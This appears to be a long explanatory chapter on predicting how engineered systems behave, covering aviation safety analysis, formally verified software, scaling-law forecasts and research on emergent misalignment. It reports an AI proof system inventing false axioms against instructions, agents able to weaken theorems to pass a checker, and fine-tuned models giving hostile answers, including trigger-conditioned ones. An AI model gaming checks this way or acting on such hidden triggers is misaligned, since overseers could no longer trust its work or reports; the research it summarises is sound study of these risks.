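The engineering historians Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant respond to such doubts by arguing that engineers need useful answers more than perfect ones, and that most technology works most of the time. Downer accepts this for ordinary products but not for claims of one failure in a billion hours. Ord and colleagues' calculation about flawed arguments supports Downer on this point.

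The 787 battery is a more awkward case for Downer than it first appears. It was a new technology for large airliners, and it failed far more often than predicted, as his argument would suggest. But GS Yuasa had based its predicted failure rate on the service record of 14,000 similar cells. The method went wrong because the cells were not similar enough in the ways that mattered, and only a closer study of the design and its use could have revealed that. Downer's account gives no rule for deciding beforehand which systems are similar enough. He acknowledges in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that regulators could never perfectly define a "light modification".

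The Boeing 737 MAX had the same difficulty. It was the latest version of an airliner that had been in service for decades, but two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after Boeing had added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees signs of a decline in Boeing's engineering culture. A long service record therefore supports confidence in a new version only if somebody has analysed the changes correctly.

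The NTSB recommended that aircraft makers state and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments, and force a cell into thermal runaway in a battery installed as it would be on the aircraft. These steps would probably have exposed the branch missing from Boeing's fault tree, and Boeing might then have fitted an enclosure before the first flight. They would not have established a failure rate of one in 10 million hours. A fault tree is more useful for finding weaknesses in a design than for measuring how rarely it will fail.

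*Design for Validation*, by the NASA researchers Johnson and Butler, suggests designing systems so that their reliability is easier to analyze. It argues that accurate analysis is practical only if a model has few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways. The 787 battery had only eight cells, but heat and electric currents passed between them in complex ways after a failure, and Boeing's model left out these interactions.

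## Software proved correct against its specification

A program's source code describes its workings far more completely than Boeing's model described the 787 battery. The code specifies every step the computer should take, so engineers can sometimes prove what a program will do instead of estimating it from tests. Researchers who searched proved programs for faults found few in the parts the proofs covered. Most of the faults were in the surrounding unproved code or in the proofs' assumptions.

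### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its formal specification, a written statement of what it should do. A proof about a sorting program can cover every list of every length. A test covers only one list at a time, and there are about 2 × 10^96 possible lists of ten whole numbers, each stored in 32 binary digits, so nobody can test the program on all of them.

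Suppose a program sorts numbers by inserting them one at a time into a new list, each in front of the first larger number. The new list starts empty, so it starts in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, so it is in order after every step, including the last. Proofs about real programs are much longer, so people write them in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms each step.

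A proof is only as useful as its specification. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a proof checker cannot catch a mistaken specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Even then, it sets no time limit, so a program that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one would also satisfy it. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements, so at a billion a second the program could take 77 years.

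Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proof, and after its developers added one feature, they needed about a person-year to verify it again. Developers have therefore usually proved only the most critical parts of a system correct and tested the rest.

### Random tests of C compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, so a faulty compiler can break a correct program. CompCert is a compiler for the C language with a machine-checked proof. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) state that if CompCert translates a program successfully, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, the translation is guaranteed to behave as the original should. According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified,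 Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), anyone relying on this guarantee must also trust the proof checker, the tools that turn the proved compiler into a runnable program, and CompCert's formal model of C.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program had only one correct meaning and ended by printing a number calculated from its variables. The team compiled the same program with several compilers and ran the results. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually identified it. Voting fails if several compilers make the same mistake, and Butler and Finelli raised this objection to relying on separately written programs. But in these tests the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce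 the same wrong output.

Over three years, the team reported more than 325 faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Six faults in CompCert's front end, which first processes the source code, caused silent mistranslation. The proof did not cover the front end at the time. Two more faults arose because CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected instructions that exceeded the limit, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

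The team found no mistranslations in CompCert's proved middle section, which improves the code's efficiency, although it found faults in the same part of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the team had found no mistranslations in the version under development. Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, recursion or fractional numbers, so it could not reveal faults in how CompCert handles those. But the team tested the other compilers under the same limits, and the commercial ones failed within hours.

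Users can allow for the parts of a program that its proof does not cover. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers use the CompCert compiler but strictly avoid its unproved extensions.

### Sixteen faults in verified distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers work together over a network, for example by keeping copies of the same data so that the service survives if one fails. They follow a protocol, a set of rules for staying consistent when messages arrive late or get lost. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, for bugs. They read the code, and also ran the systems while deliberately causing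 errors such as duplicated network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

They found 16 faults, none in how the systems carried out their protocols. In a year of fault reports from four unverified systems in real use, they counted 12 protocol faults, with at least one in each. The researchers warn against comparing total fault counts, because the unverified systems had many more features and users. The difference in protocol faults is still good evidence that the proofs helped, since protocols are notoriously hard to program correctly.

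Eleven of the faults involved the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and disk. This is where Simon's inner environment meets the outer one. Nine of these faults could crash or hang a server. In one case, Verdi erased its old saved data before safely writing the new data, so a crash between the two steps would lose both. In another, code generated from a proved function ran out of memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

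Two faults were in specifications, and one of them was a real version of the sorting example. IronFleet's software carried out each request only once even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the check for duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a fault. The researchers counted it as one because most applications built on such a system would rely on each request being carried out only once.

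The last three faults were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool, for example, reported success if the program searching for a proof had crashed, even when the code being verified contained a false statement.

Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference between proved and unproved code by how many mistakes it takes to cause a failure. In unproved code, one programming mistake is enough. Proved code can violate its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and the verification has a matching fault that lets it through. A checked proof removes most of the risk of what Ord and colleagues call calculation error, but the model of the network, the memory or the users' needs may still be wrong.

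The researchers also built a tool that looks for gaps in a specification. It disables pieces of a program at random and reports any damaged version that still passes verification. Each such version shows something the program does that its specification does not require, and the developers can then decide whether to add it to the specification.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have made proofs much easier to produce. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. The model proved all of them in about 380 hours of computing. People had already proved these theorems, but the model also proved 72 that had no earlier proof in the language Lean.

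Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, report that their AI system took 11.4 hours and $467 to verify an encryption library used by the messaging app Signal. The library's developers had needed three people for five months, although the AI system started with the top-level specifications and a set of trusted facts already written.

An earlier version of that system reported finishing 97.1 per cent of the work. An audit then found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms that the AI had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. The AI had been told not to add axioms, but no program enforced this. The one rule that a program did enforce, a ban on changing the specification, held throughout. Kan and colleagues likewise had to check that the original theorem was still there, because an AI agent free to edit the file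 could weaken or delete the theorem and still satisfy the proof checker.

AI agents also wrote and proved lean-zip, a file-compression program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million test runs that found no memory errors in the proved code. They did find a crash in the unproved code that opens archives, and a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software that all Lean programs use. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged.

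Faults in cryptographic libraries mostly follow the same pattern. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, reports on nine years of use of HACL*, a library he helped develop. Its developers twice found errors in its specifications, but users more often found faults in about 1,800 lines of unproved C code, compared with about 135,000 lines generated from the proved part.

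*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) gives the clearest exceptions. It describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux, which Bhargavan also works on, and in a related library. Nine were in unproved code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs themselves, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had yet found a fault in libcrux's verified code, and Kobeissi expanded his study after that. So an engineer should examine the unproved code first, but cannot assume that everything labelled verified is correct.

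Proof checkers can have faults too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) showed that a specially crafted program could make Lean's core checker accept a proof that 0 = 1. A separately written checker had also accepted a forged proof that used the same flaw. Lean's developers had a fix available the day after someone traced the cause.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw outside the core. A Lean function's mathematical definition and its compiled code gave different results, and the company used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Lean's list of assumptions did show that the short proof relied on the compiler. An ordinary user is unlikely to find either flaw by accident, but an AI system searching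 for any proof the checker will accept might. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because AI systems are so good at exploiting these flaws.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

No program can verify every other program automatically. A result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936 shows that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could decide this. Another program, D, could then read the text of any program and use H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. D would run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own text, D would therefore stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

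Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Sorting correctly is one such property. To find out whether a program P stops, one could write a second program that runs P and then sorts a list. The second program sorts correctly only if P stops, so a method that could always recognise a correct sorting program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

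These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. They do not make any given program unpredictable, so the proof about the sorting program above still holds. Automatic verifiers therefore sometimes raise false alarms or fail to reach an answer, while proof checkers rely on people or language models to find the proof.

Predicting what one short program will do can still be very hard. A few lines of code could search for numbers that violate Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if they found any. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove the theorem, and so to prove that this program never stops. Running the program for all that time would not have settled the question. For any consistent set of axioms a proof checker uses, some programs run forever but cannot be proved to do so from those axioms.

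The theorems assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states. The practical obstacle is usually the amount of computation the analysis needs. Yang and colleagues dealt with the halting problem by setting time limits, because about 10 per cent of Csmith's programs apparently never stopped.

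### Systems that must be run to be predicted

Some researchers argue that the only way to predict certain simple systems is to work through them step by step. In a 1997 paper, the philosopher Mark Bedau called a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if it follows from a system's rules and starting conditions but can be derived only by simulation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its result in far fewer steps than the process takes.

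Wolfram studied rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule determines each new row from the one before. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. From one black cell, this rule produces an intricate pattern of nested triangles, yet a formula gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row directly. Rule 30 is almost as simple but produces a pattern that looks partly random, and Wolfram found no such formula for it.

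Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists, and Rule 90 shows that a complicated pattern can have one. Computer scientists have proved that no single method can always work out what a program will do in a given number of steps much faster than by running it. Like the proof about the halting problem, this one concerns programs in general, so it does not establish whether Rule 30 has a shortcut.

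Even if a system is irreducible, its design may be enough to predict its behaviour. A simulation needs only the rules and the starting conditions, not data on past behaviour, and engineers can run a copy of a program before anyone depends on it. But each run covers only one starting point, so simulation, like testing, leaves other cases unchecked.

People can prove some properties of a system even when they must simulate it to learn its details. Under Rule 30, the pattern from one black cell can never spread by more than one cell per step on either side. Yang and colleagues had to run a random program to learn what number it would print, but CompCert's proof implied that its proved stages would not change that number, and the tests found no case where they did.

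Donaldson and colleagues have started a project called Keystone, which aims to prove that the software running a language model correctly computes the function defined by the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The proof would apply to every input, but it would not show whether the model's answers were true or safe.

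## Forecasting a language model's abilities from smaller models

Developers mostly learn which tasks a language model can do by testing the finished model, because a proof like the one Keystone aims for would not show this. They would like to know earlier, since a large training run can cost millions of dollars and a new ability may require new precautions. They can forecast one overall measure of a large model's quality quite accurately by first training much smaller models. Forecasts for particular tasks are much less reliable, and forecasts of misbehaviour need other methods.

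### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, a program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The architecture determines which calculations the model performs with its weights.

The weights start random. In the first stage, called pre-training, a program takes passages from a huge collection of text and compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next. It then changes the weights slightly to give the right token a higher probability, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers then fine-tune the model on less material to make it more useful, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in these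 two stages, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

A language model's design specification describes how to train it but does not list what it will be able to do. For example, predicting what follows "37 + 48 =" is easier for a model that can add, so a model may learn to add during pre-training. It may also only memorise common sums, and nobody can tell from the specification which will happen. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks that people later give a model, and that probably nobody knows all the tasks existing models can do.

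### Training loss and scaling laws

The training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and 1 per cent gives 4.6. The training loss is the average of these losses over many tokens. Developers also measure the loss on text they have kept out of training.

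*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, describes how the loss depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. The team trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula, called a scaling law, to their final losses:

L(N,D) = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because a writer can often choose any of several reasonable words and even the best possible predictions will sometimes be wrong. The second term is the extra loss from too few weights, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

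Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, rebuilt much of the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the five constants. They got E = 1.8172, a = 482.01, α = 0.3478, b = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with one billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 ≈ 2.53

For a model with 70 times as many weights and 70 times as much text, it gives

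L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The amount of computation used in training, known as compute, is roughly proportional to N times D, so the second model needs about 4,900 times as much as the first. The typical probability given to the right token, e^(−L), is about 8 per cent for the first model and 14 per cent for the second. Unlimited weights and text would raise it only to about 16 per cent.

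Extrapolating this far requires accurate constants. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, the formula still gives 2.53 for the small model, but it gives 1.92 instead of 1.97 for the large one. The difference is about a tenth of the forecast improvement. The original fit contained what Ord and colleagues would call a calculation error, because the fitting program stopped before it found the best constants. This also made the constants look far too certain. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins of error this narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula's forecasts became worse as the gap in compute between the small models and the large one grew.

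The formula summarises a pattern in past training runs. The Shuttle's engineers knew from aerodynamic theory which ratios a scale model had to match, but no comparably well-tested theory guarantees that a larger language model will follow the same curve.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 are the best-known use of scaling laws on a large commercial model. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It used a simpler formula that depends only on compute C:

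L(C) = aC^b + c

It fitted the constants to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems, which involve writing short computer programs. Small models solve some of these problems too rarely to measure their success rate, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it assumed that the average of −log(success rate) would fall smoothly as compute increased, and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its forecasts before training finished. The published chart shows a very accurate forecast for the third-easiest group. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

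These forecasts are impressive, but they covered tasks that small models could already do sometimes. GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10 per cent. OpenAI did not report a forecast of GPT-4's score on this exam. It also withheld the model's size, the compute used to train it and the details of its training data, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasts it did report.

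OpenAI gave one example of a result that extrapolation would have got wrong. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $20 is worth taking even if it loses, because its average return is $7. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples in the prompt are misleading, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. Larger models had scored worse than smaller ones, perhaps because they were better at picking up this pattern, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

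### Sudden jumps in ability

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On three-digit addition and subtraction, one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute grew by several factors of ten. Scores then rose sharply with the 13-billion-weight model, which took about 2 × 10^22 arithmetic operations to train. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

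Researchers can also misjudge why a model's test scores fail to improve as it gets larger. Even at its largest size, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance after its developers increased it to 540 billion weights, without the major changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

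Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, its chance of success is p^10:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
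|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises smoothly. In the right column, the first 20 points of improvement raise the score to only about 11 per cent, and the last 19 raise it to 90 per cent. On a test of 100 such problems, a model at 60 per cent per step would more likely than not solve none, and so would appear to have no ability. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers switched to metrics that gave credit for partly correct sums, the models' ability to add improved gradually.

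Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still close to chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which have no intermediate steps to mark.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) helps explain the multiple-choice results. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 per cent chooses correctly if no wrong answer has more than 25 per cent, but incorrectly if one has 40 per cent. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

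The choice of metric convincingly explains the jump in arithmetic scores, but the jump still matters, because someone who needs a correct total gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right. The smoother metric can reveal progress before the jump, though it still may not give a precise forecast. For example, if a forecaster predicts 90 per cent accuracy per step and the true figure is anywhere from 88 to 92, the chance of getting ten steps right ranges from 28 to 43 per cent.

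### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used results from an earlier study to check whether scores on 46 tasks improved predictably, along a simple curve, as the loss fell. Scores did so on only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

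Small changes in method could also alter the result. One comparison used models trained on two different collections of text. Among models with the same loss on ordinary web text, those trained on one collection were better at answering questions in a conversation. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, models trained on the other collection did better.

The 39 per cent figure reflects current practice on a particular set of tasks, and better measurement might raise it. For example, one reading test showed a trend in the first study, which covered a wider range of losses, but not in the second, where the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

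None of the 46 tasks required a model to write its own answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested forecasts on school mathematics problems, which do require this. Within one family of models, they set aside the largest model's result and forecast it from the results of the smaller ones. Forecasts based on compute were reliable only if at least one smaller model had about a hundredth or more of the largest model's compute. OpenAI extrapolated much further for HumanEval, by a factor of 1,000. Its training runs may have been better controlled, but it had also left out the problems that were hardest to forecast.

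### Small experiments and better measurements

Researchers disagree about how small a useful experiment can be. Surveys found that scaling laws from models with fewer than 100 million weights were unreliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this unreliability to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much to change the weights at each step. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations, a law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models needed less searching because a larger share of the possible settings worked well.

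Even these laws were reliable only for models not much larger than the ones used to fit them. When the team fitted the law several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. This affected a comparison of two architectures. One did better at every size where the laws were reliable, but the prediction of whether the other would eventually overtake it depended on whether the team assumed that both had the same minimum loss, E.

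The team also relied on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. A developer comparing two architectures can therefore choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities the model will have, but only if both are trained on the same data.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general loss with a measurement closer to the task. The researchers run a written solution through a model and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the token that came next in the solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the steps of a good solution. The researchers combined 80 such measurements, chose the weighting using four difficult tests, and used it to rank 18 models on two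 others. On average, their rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with the true rankings, where 1 is a perfect match. Rankings by loss on general text had a correlation of only 0.36.

They also used about the first 6 per cent of a training run to forecast the final scores of one model with 7 billion weights. Across ten easier tests, their method's average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. However, one of the two older methods did better on five of the ten tests. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, all three methods fitted the early results well, but the forecast from the loss missed the final score by 9 points, so a good fit to early data was weak evidence of a good forecast. The researchers have not shown that the method works for forecasting from small models to large ones, or for AI agents.

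Another approach is to forecast a training run from the records of earlier ones. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the records of 144 runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, it forecast the later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A standard formula had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true later loss. The formula's errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones. The neural network was also more accurate than the formula on unfamiliar families, but it needed data from the first part of the new run, so it could not forecast a model's scores before training began.

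### The best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They used records of thousands of models with openly available weights, including many that different groups had fine-tuned in different ways. For each of six tests, they drew a curve that 98 per cent of models at each level of compute should fall below, then checked whether models released in the following months stayed below it.

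On four of the tests, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The researchers estimate that the attainable score on these problems for a model with 13 billion weights rose from about 3 to 94 per cent over the period they studied. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose only from 15 to 52 per cent. Better training methods had raised the mathematics scores that a model of that size could reach, so compute alone predicted them poorly.

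In the main test, the researchers compared older and newer models only where their compute overlapped. The stable results therefore show that a limit can hold for several months at familiar scales, but not that the curve predicts the scores of models much larger than any before. The curve also gives the score the best developers reach, and most models fall well short of it.

### Extrapolating a public trend

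People outside the laboratories usually cannot train a series of small models or see a new model's loss, but they can extrapolate from published scores. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. A line rising from there at 14 points a year reaches about 168 in November 2026. That month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported that it had beaten the trend. The trend gave a useful rough forecast, but it was six points too low. That gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier rate and is about twice the uncertainty of roughly three points either way that Epoch AI gives for the leading models of spring 2026.

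Epoch AI found an earlier, sharper change in the trend, when the rate of improvement rose by 90 per cent in April 2024. Extrapolating the older rate would have predicted only about half the progress of the next two years. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful results. Past scores contained no information about these methods. Someone who knew about the new training plans might have expected faster progress, but would have had little basis for calculating how much faster.

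A single index also hides differences between tasks. A model could match the forecast score exactly by improving greatly at mathematics and hardly at all at reading, so developers still have to test whether it can do a particular job.

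## Fine-tuning on insecure code and its unexpected effects

Testing a model for a particular job can miss unexpected changes in its other behaviour. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that some language models they had fine-tuned to write insecure computer code then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the interests or values of the people it should serve. Researchers the team surveyed had not expected the result. Other teams can now partly predict which questions will bring out the effect. They are less able to predict whether new training data will cause it, and they still disagree about why it happens.

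### The experiment and its controls

The team found the effect by accident. thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from the week of the announcement, quotes Betley's account. In an earlier project, the team had trained models to write insecure code to see whether the models could report that they did so. When asked whether they were aligned with human values, these models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

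Each of the roughly 6,000 training examples paired a request for code with a reply that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which the user wants a script that fetches alerts from permitted web addresses. The code in the reply is meant to allow only the addresses of a firm called "mycompany", but a dot in the pattern it checks them against can stand for any character, so an attacker could get past the check by registering the name "notmycompany".

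The main model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest available at the time. After the training, it sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6 per cent, the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the training, 7.5 per cent of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code.

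At such rates, a brief check can easily miss the problem. If 6 per cent of answers are misaligned, a tester who reads ten has a 54 per cent chance of seeing none. The post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports that a retrained GPT-4o, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, talked about making kindness mandatory.

Betley and colleagues also varied the training data to find out what mattered:

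| Training data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, flaw not mentioned | Some misaligned answers |
| Secure code for similar requests | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned answers only with the trigger |
| Lists of numbers such as 666 and 911 | Some misaligned answers |

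The researchers also compared the insecure-code models with a model that would comply with harmful requests, and found that the models behaved differently. This difference counts against the view that training on insecure code merely removed a filter.

The security-class control is the most informative, because the replies still contained insecure code and only the reason for writing it had changed. Evans later said in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, that a legitimate request removes most of the misalignment, but some of it may be conditional. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites follow-up work in which models passed the standard tests after such changes but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

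### What the training specification left open

The fine-tuning specification consisted only of a starting model, the examples, one pass through them in batches of four, and the usual objective of making the example replies more probable. The examples contained none of the hostile statements the model later produced.

The objective also did not determine how far the change would spread. A model that wrote insecure code but stayed helpful otherwise would have met it just as well as one that became generally hostile. The objective allowed an outcome that nobody wanted, as did the specification that the sorting program satisfied by returning an empty list. To predict which outcome would result, a forecaster would have needed to know how GPT-4o's weights linked hidden security flaws to other bad behaviour, and nobody could read that from the weights.

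Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. In the announcement that thezvi reproduces, Evans explained that the respondents rated how surprising they would find each result in a long list that included the real ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

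Evans called it a little survey, and a person can find an outcome surprising while still giving it some chance. But the respondents had an easier task than a real forecaster, because they only had to recognise a plausible result, not think of it. Evans also knew of no theory that had implied the effect. The commentator Colin Fraser had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would change others unpredictably, which was correct but too vague for a developer to know what to test.

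A 2023 study had already found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data were harmless. Science Media Centre's *“Bad behaviour” begets “bad behaviour” in AI* quotes an expert who therefore found it unsurprising that fine-tuning could make a model dangerous, but who did not expect such narrow training to have such broad effects. Someone taking an outside view based on the earlier cases would have expected the model to refuse fewer harmful requests, but not to volunteer praise for Nazis.

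### Unpredicted or unpredictable

The survey is evidence that nobody had forecast the result. It doesn't show that nobody could have forecast it from what was then available, which is a much stronger claim. A developer can easily obtain such a result before anyone relies on a model by fine-tuning a copy and questioning it, much as Betley's team did. The hard part is knowing to ask a model trained on code about unrelated subjects, such as dinner parties.

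Later research has tried to forecast the result without a trial run, with mixed success. Once researchers know that the effect occurs, they can forecast to a useful extent where it will be strongest. They can forecast only roughly whether a dataset will cause a known type of misbehaviour, and they need many earlier results to do so. They have several explanations for the effect but don't agree on which is right.

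### Predicting which questions are affected

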